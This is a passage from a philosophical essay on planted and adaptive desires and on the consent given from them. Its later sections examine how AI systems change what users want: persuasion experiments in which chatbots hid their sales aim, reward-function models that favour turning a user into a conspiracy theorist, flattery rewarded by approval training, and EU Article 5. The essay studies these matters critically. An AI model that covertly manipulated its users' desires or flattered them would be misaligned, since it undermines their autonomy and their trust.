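Some planted desires don't replace anything. Baumann and Cramer borrow an example from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann about someone who wants to go to the theatre. She might want to see the main actor or just want company, and there may be no fact about which it is until she answers that question. If a friend tells her that she is obviously lonely, and she accepts this, she may come to want company because he said so. He has influenced her, perhaps deliberately, but he hasn't overridden an earlier preference. This seems less serious than what the manager did, though a person who regularly let someone else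 tell her what she wanted would have a serious problem.

### When the persuader starts with the meta-preference

The hardest case is one in which a persuader first shapes the standard by which a person will judge the desire. Suppose a consultancy hires a young man who enjoys his work but also likes cycling, seeing his friends and taking long holidays. For a year the partner who looks after him praises people who live for their work, seats him next to them at dinners, and seems a little disappointed whenever he mentions his weekends. He gradually comes to want to care about little except work. The partner then tells him about a coaching course that helps people lose interest in other things. He signs up gladly, understanding exactly how the course works, and two years later he hardly ever thinks about cycling.

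His behaviour on the course looks like character planning, because he intends the change, knows how it works, and acts on a preference about his own preferences. But the partner gave him that preference. Baumann and Cramer call this normative power, and mention organisations that promote a work ethic and so shape what their members want from work.

If autonomy requires only that a person's first-order and second-order desires agree, the recruit is autonomous, even though the partner set out to produce that agreement. Crisp's appeal to our dislike of manipulation does not help much either, because the partner could have spent part of the year persuading the recruit that only insecure people worry about who influences them.

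Colburn can do better because he also looks at the history of the higher-order preference. He says that when such a preference has a covert explanation, the preferences it shapes may count as adaptive rather than planned. His verdict on the recruit therefore depends on the first year. Suppose the partner had said at the start, "We are going to seat you beside these people until you want to be like them." If the recruit would have laughed and kept his distance, the influence was covert, and the openness of the course does not change that. If he would have gone along with it, he probably already had some sympathy with the ideal.

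But suppose the recruit later learns everything the partner did and is grateful to him. Colburn allows that a person who learns of a covert influence may find independent reasons for the preference, which then explain it. The recruit's reasons are that he is good at his job, his clients rely on him, and cycling was, he says, a waste of time. But he judges all of this by the standard the partner gave him, so it is not clear that his reasons are independent of the partner's influence.

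Parents and teachers shape everyone's standards, so it would be no use requiring that nobody else had shaped the recruit's. It may be more helpful to ask whether he could ever use a standard to criticize the person who planted it. A child whose parents teach her to be honest may one day condemn them for being dishonest. The recruit, however, has learned that work comes first, and by that standard he will approve of nearly anything the firm asks him to do.

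This question doesn't settle every case. A father who brings up his daughter to love music has not manipulated her, though a love of music gives her no grounds for criticising him. We have more reason to be suspicious when the persuader profits from the approval, as the consultancy does. Even then, the recruit might have chosen the same life without encouragement, and we can't find out by asking him now.

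### Agreement given from a planted desire

Planted desires matter in practice partly because people act on them when they give consent, and consent changes what others may do. An invitation, for example, makes someone who walks into my house a guest rather than a trespasser. Suppose that a year after he stopped promoting packers, the warehouse manager offers them a small bonus if they sign a contract that gives up any future claim to promotion. Most of them sign cheerfully. Does their agreement count for as much as it would have if he had not changed what they wanted?

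The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) explains why such cases are puzzling. The people who consent really have the preferences they act on, and there may be nothing wrong with what they prefer. A person may put others first, or value almost nothing in her own life except being productive, and we might admire her for it. If her consent is less than fully effective, the fault must lie in the history of her preferences. But outside influence alone can't be the fault, since it helps to form everybody's preferences.

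David Enoch (2020) thinks consent is extremely important but also often suspicious, and in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, he tries to make sense of both claims from a largely liberal point of view. He argues that adaptive preferences have a rationality flaw, but that it isn't clear whether this flaw matters morally or politically. This seems right, because irrational people can give valid consent. For example, a man who sells his car cheaply because he thinks red cars are unlucky has still validly consented to the sale. For Enoch, the important question is whether an adaptive preference also has an autonomy flaw.

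*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which is roughly having the last word about one's own affairs, from autonomy as nonalienation, which is living by values and commitments that are really one's own. Nobody forced the packers to sign the contract, so they had the last word on it. But they may have signed out of an indifference that the manager had arranged, rather than out of commitments of their own.

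We still need a way to tell when a preference has the autonomy flaw. One answer, close to Enoch's, is to discount consent when injustice has shaped the preference behind it. This would explain why the mountain guide's choices deserve full weight, while those of the wife who resigned herself to her husband's rule are more doubtful. Both women stopped wanting something they could not have, but an accident limited the guide's options, whereas the wife's husband wrongly limited hers.

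One objection is that injustice also shapes preferences that nobody would want to discount. A woman might become a housing lawyer, and agree to work long hours for little pay, because a landlord illegally evicted her family when she was a child. Injustice explains her ambition, but the ambition seems entirely her own. A defender could reply that injustice undermines a preference only when it leads the person to put up with that same injustice. This answers the lawyer example but doesn't yet cover people such as the cinema's customers.

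The appeal to injustice also risks being circular when someone has planted the desire. The warehouse manager was presumably entitled to hire supervisors from outside. If he still wronged the packers, the most natural explanation is that he interfered with their autonomy. But then we have to know that their preferences are not autonomous before we can say that he wronged them, and we appealed to injustice in order to find out whether they are autonomous.

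If the consent is defective, there is a further worry. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, notes that on Enoch's view such choices lack the usual protection against interference by others. Victims of injustice would then also lose some of their authority over their own lives. A social worker could apparently overrule the wife more easily than a woman with a kinder husband, even when the wife knows perfectly well what she is doing.

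The other accounts lead to different conclusions about the packers. Arrington would accept their agreement as long as they did not reject their indifference once they became aware of it. For Colburn, if the indifference depended on their not knowing what was happening to them, they did not decide for themselves that promotion was worthless, and their agreement is not fully autonomous. Elster says little about consent, but he would not let the manager defend the policy by pointing out that nobody minds it any more.

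It also matters who wants to rely on the agreement. The manager should not be able to hold the packers to a contract they signed because of an indifference he planned. But if one of the packers tells her sister that she doesn't want help applying for a supervisor's job elsewhere, the sister should probably tell her what the manager did and then take her at her word. Similarly, if the woman from the cinema buys her ice cream from a van outside whose owner knew nothing about the hidden frames, he can keep her money, but the cinema ought to refund her if she bought it in the foyer.

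The smoker agreed to let the hypnotist make her dislike cigarettes, so she can't complain when that dislike leads her to refuse one. But if he also planted a wish to come back every week, he should not keep the fees for those visits, even if she pays them willingly.

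## What changes when the persuader is an AI system?

The hypnotist and the warehouse manager both knew which desires they were changing. But a company that runs an AI system may change what its users want without anyone at the company choosing the change or even finding out.

Suppose a woman talks to an AI assistant every day. It could change what she wants in four ways. Its maker, paid by a cruise line, could instruct it to make her want cruises. Its maker could train it only to keep people talking, and after a year she might prefer its company to her friends'. It could suggest the same few kinds of restaurant until she no longer cared for any others. Or she could ask it to help her stop wanting cigarettes.

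| What the system does | Who intends the change in her wants? | Nearest of Elster's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes cruises on instruction | The maker | Manipulation, unless it works openly by giving good reasons |
| Keeps her talking because training rewarded this | Nobody | None fits well |
| Shows her only a few kinds of restaurant | Perhaps nobody, perhaps the maker | Adaptation if nobody intends it, manipulation if the maker does |
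| Helps her give up cigarettes | She does | Character planning with help |

### A system with instructions to persuade

An AI assistant instructed to sell cruises serves the same purpose as the hidden frames in the cinema, and its maker is the one doing the manipulating. The difference is how well such a system might work.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI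 systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of this advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

The fourth experiment measured what people did. After a chat of about ten minutes, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

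A person can come to support a policy, or give away 21 pence, without acquiring a lasting desire. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who rated the policies again, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on what people gave from a new £1 bonus. A single conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect. But many people talk to an assistant every day, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

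### Does the persuader have to mean it?

Elster thought Methodist preachers succeeded only because they believed what they preached. People dispute whether an AI system believes anything, but its maker can have it argue for a position either way. If persuasion required sincerity, a system that argued without belief should fail to persuade.

The AI systems changed people's opinions, but so did the competitive debaters, who are used to arguing for positions they do not hold. The systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for this did not reduce their advantage, so they did not win by sounding more convinced. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. People also had little idea when they were hearing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether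 they felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Elster could fairly reply that he was writing about resignation and obedience, not opinions on policy. A congregation also knows its preacher for years and may see him dining with the mill owner, while the participants had 14 minutes with a stranger. But this reply suggests that a preacher needs sincerity mainly because people would otherwise discover that he is insincere. A user cannot observe an AI assistant outside their conversations and would have to learn about its instructions some other way, so the need for sincerity probably limits an AI system less than it limits a preacher.

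### Would the desire survive disclosure?

Colburn's test is whether an influence would still explain a desire once the person knew about it. One way to find out is to reveal the influence and let people choose again. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did something close to this with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each chose a book to receive from a large catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored.

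| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

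The warning and labels made so little difference to people's choices that it could have been due to chance. This is less surprising given that a buyer can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote a book, but not that she likes the book because of how the chatbot described it.

Next, the researchers offered each person one dollar in place of the book, and about a third kept the book. They then explained the experiment, named the sponsored titles and made the same offer again. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points.

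Most of the people who had kept their books therefore still wanted them, but this figure may overstate the share who still wanted sponsored books, because it includes people who never chose one. Suppose 35 people in 100 kept their books at first and 30 did so afterwards. If the chatbot had persuaded 61 in 100 to choose sponsored books, and they kept them as often as everyone else, about 21 of the 35 people had kept sponsored books. If all 5 people who changed their minds were among those 21, nearly a quarter of the people with sponsored books gave them up.

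On Colburn's view, these people may have wanted their books only because they did not know what had influenced them. But the drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, even though the researchers had hidden less from them. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop to reactance, and a person who resents a sales technique may give up a book she had good reasons to want. The experiment also measured only choices made within one session, so it did not test whether anyone still wanted the book a week later or had acquired a taste for others like it.

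### A change that nobody intended

An assistant can also change its user's wants without instructions from its maker. Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, which gives a system's behaviour numerical rewards and makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. If the reward is the number of clicks, training will favour whatever produces clicks, including changing the user so that she clicks more later.

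Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of AI systems that can change what people want. A *reward function* scores each of the system's actions by how much a person values it, and in their model those actions can change the function. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100, but it also makes him like them, so each later one scores +100. The total is −100 after one, 0 after two and +100 after three. If training rewards the total, and each action is scored by what Bob thinks at the time, the highest-scoring policy over three or more steps is to make him a conspiracy theorist.

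Training on approval carries a similar risk. Developers commonly ask people to compare finished replies, then reward the system for producing the kind those people prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward flattery, an air of authority or leaving out awkward information. When it does, *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, partly defeats its own purpose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the general problem in recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, as an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. These arguments concern what training rewards and do not establish how often systems in use have changed anyone's desires.

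Bob does not fit well anywhere in Elster's scheme. His new interest in conspiracy theories is not character planning, because he didn't plan it, or sour grapes, because he wasn't frustrated. Manipulation requires somebody to shape his wants for their own ends, and nobody set out to give him this interest. But the change was not an accident, because the system's training kept the behaviour that produced it, and the company earns money from his clicks. Lukes thought that, through this kind of feedback, a benefit to the powerful could explain a desire that nobody had planned.

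We could still call it manipulation on the ground that the company is responsible for its system. That argument is more convincing once the company knows what the system is doing. If its staff can see users' tastes shifting and profits rising, and they leave the training as it is, they are not very different from a mill owner who funds the chapel that keeps his workers patient. Until the company knows, "negligence" seems a better word.

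However, Bob's desire formed in the same way regardless of what the company knows. Colburn's criterion has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. We can ask whether Bob would still find the theories convincing if he learned that a program had selected them because they would make him click.

### Whose preferences should the system serve?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that a developer might give the system to avoid the problem. A system that serves Bob's initial preferences may hold him to them after he has changed his mind for good reasons. One that serves his final preferences can succeed by giving him preferences that are easy to satisfy, as Berlin's ruler did. Considering only the next click doesn't help either, because a misleading headline can get that click even though the system loses the user's trust later.

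Under one of the more cautious goals that Carroll and colleagues consider, the system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, this rule would have prevented industrialization, because people in the earlier society preferred things as they were. Carroll and colleagues found that the rule permitted only inaction in several of their own examples. They concluded that each of the eight goals either risks influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical.

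### When the system chooses what she sees

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which recommender systems narrowed what people came across and chose, without making them more satisfied overall. This does not establish that anyone's tastes changed, because a woman whose assistant shows her only Italian restaurants will choose Italian restaurants whatever else she likes, even in a city full of other kinds.

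Elster's test for the labourer would help here. Suppose she used to enjoy Vietnamese food, and someone now shows her the full list of restaurants. If she books a Vietnamese one, only her options had narrowed, but if she passes over them all, her tastes have probably narrowed too.

Even then, this need not be sour grapes. The fox gave up something he wanted and could not have, but she may never have noticed that the Vietnamese restaurants had disappeared from her list. In that case she had no frustration to relieve and may have got used to what she saw, more like the cub born behind the fence, who never hopes for grapes. If her assistant's maker shortened the list on purpose, because a user with few tastes is cheaper to serve, it did to her roughly what the manager did to his packers.

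Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, consider assistants that go further and act before the user does, for example by choosing what she will like best at a new restaurant. They quote a definition of a good assistant as one that avoids surprising its user. Avoiding surprise is sensible when booking a train, but people often learn what they like from a dish they would not have ordered. The better the assistant predicts her present tastes, the fewer chances she may have to discover new ones.

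### Asking a system for help

Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Ulysses gave his crew nearly the same instruction, but they knew the danger would end once the ship passed the Sirens. Alice may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided she would rather enjoy her meals.

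Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes an "Anchoring Problem" for personalised AI advisers. An adviser that holds a user to the values she started with keeps her from outgrowing them, but one that keeps adjusting to the person she now hopes to become may be following aspirations that its own advice produced.

Long-term use of an AI assistant raises a new difficulty for the view that a planner may use covert means as long as her decision to do so is open. The smoker decided once, and the hypnotist did what she had asked. Someone who consults an assistant every day for years keeps making new decisions, and what she asks for each time may depend on how the assistant has already changed her.

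Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser discusses a change of direction with the user instead of simply accepting or resisting it. It points out where her behaviour departs from the values she states, asks whether she is weakening or reconsidering, and leaves the decision to her. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, similarly proposes building systems that ask questions, as Socrates did. He worries that people will need AI to cope with the number of choices they face, but will lose control of their lives if it steers them by the way it presents those choices.

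Both proposals would make the influence more open, and Alice could then give her own reasons for changing course. But they rest on philosophical argument rather than trials, and the persuasion experiments suggest some caution. In those experiments, conversations full of reasons changed people's minds, and people could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. Questions can steer people too, as when an assistant asks Alice, every time she orders chips, whether this is who she wants to be. She would be safer if she also talked to a doctor or a friend.

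### Which changes are permissible?

Some AI researchers have used the philosophy of adaptive preferences directly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite Colburn when they separate permissible ways of changing preferences, which include learning and character planning, from manipulation and induced addiction. They also supplement the idea of a meta-preference with that of a *preference-change preference*, which concerns how one's preferences form. For instance, a man may want to like opera, and want to develop that taste by listening to it, not through subliminal messages.

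This covers the system trained on clicks, since people can object to how it changes them even if no one intended the change. But someone can also plant such a preference, as the partner at the consultancy could have done with his recruit.

Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it serves a person. One limit is that conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values must stay below a set level over time. Another is that she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back with the preferences she ends up with. The recruit would pass both tests, because his wants agree with one another and he is glad about how things went. The wife who trained herself to be submissive might pass too. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs well grounded and to limit manipulation, and ruling out cases like these depends almost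 entirely on those further requirements. Their theory is a sketch, and they have not tested it.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) comes closer to Elster's original complaint. It concerns the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Drawing on Sen and on research about adaptation, it argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as flourishing. It connects flourishing with informed commitments that a person endorses on reflection and can revise. Revision is a useful addition because an AI delegate could do everything a person asks while gradually making her less able to ask for anything else. That was also the most troubling thing about the wife, who had given up the wish to direct her own life.

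*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) considers whether economists could count autonomy as one more preference, and answers that it is also a condition under which preferences form. This seems right, because if autonomy mattered only as far as people wanted it, losing it would no longer matter once an AI system had made them stop wanting it.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation. The European Commission's 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote in part, prohibited subliminal techniques that distorted a person's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also prohibited systems that exploited people's vulnerability due to age or disability, on the same condition. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, objected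 that this was too narrow. It cited a meta-analysis in which subliminal messages had little effect, and argued that systems can manipulate people by arranging their choices in plain view. It also called for the law to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms.

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 goes further than the draft. Article 5 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if a technique's aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish such techniques from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy.

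Like Elster and Colburn, the legislators worried about influence that people cannot see. But Article 5 is about what a person does and the harm that follows, while "behind the back" describes how she came to want something. The chatbot that hid its aim led many people to choose a sponsored book, and few of them noticed. On Colburn's view, this may well have reduced their autonomy, but receiving one e-book instead of another does not cause significant harm.

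Bob's case is harder to judge because the word "effect" suggests a company can break the law without having planned the result, but "purposefully" suggests someone must have meant to manipulate him. The woman with the short list of restaurants probably has no claim, since her tastes narrowed over many small choices and none of them did her serious harm.

There are good reasons for a harm condition. Without one, the ban might cover much ordinary advertising, and a court can assess an injury more easily than the history of a desire. But with the condition, Article 5 allows a company to change what people want, without their noticing and for its own profit, as long as the new desires do them no significant harm.
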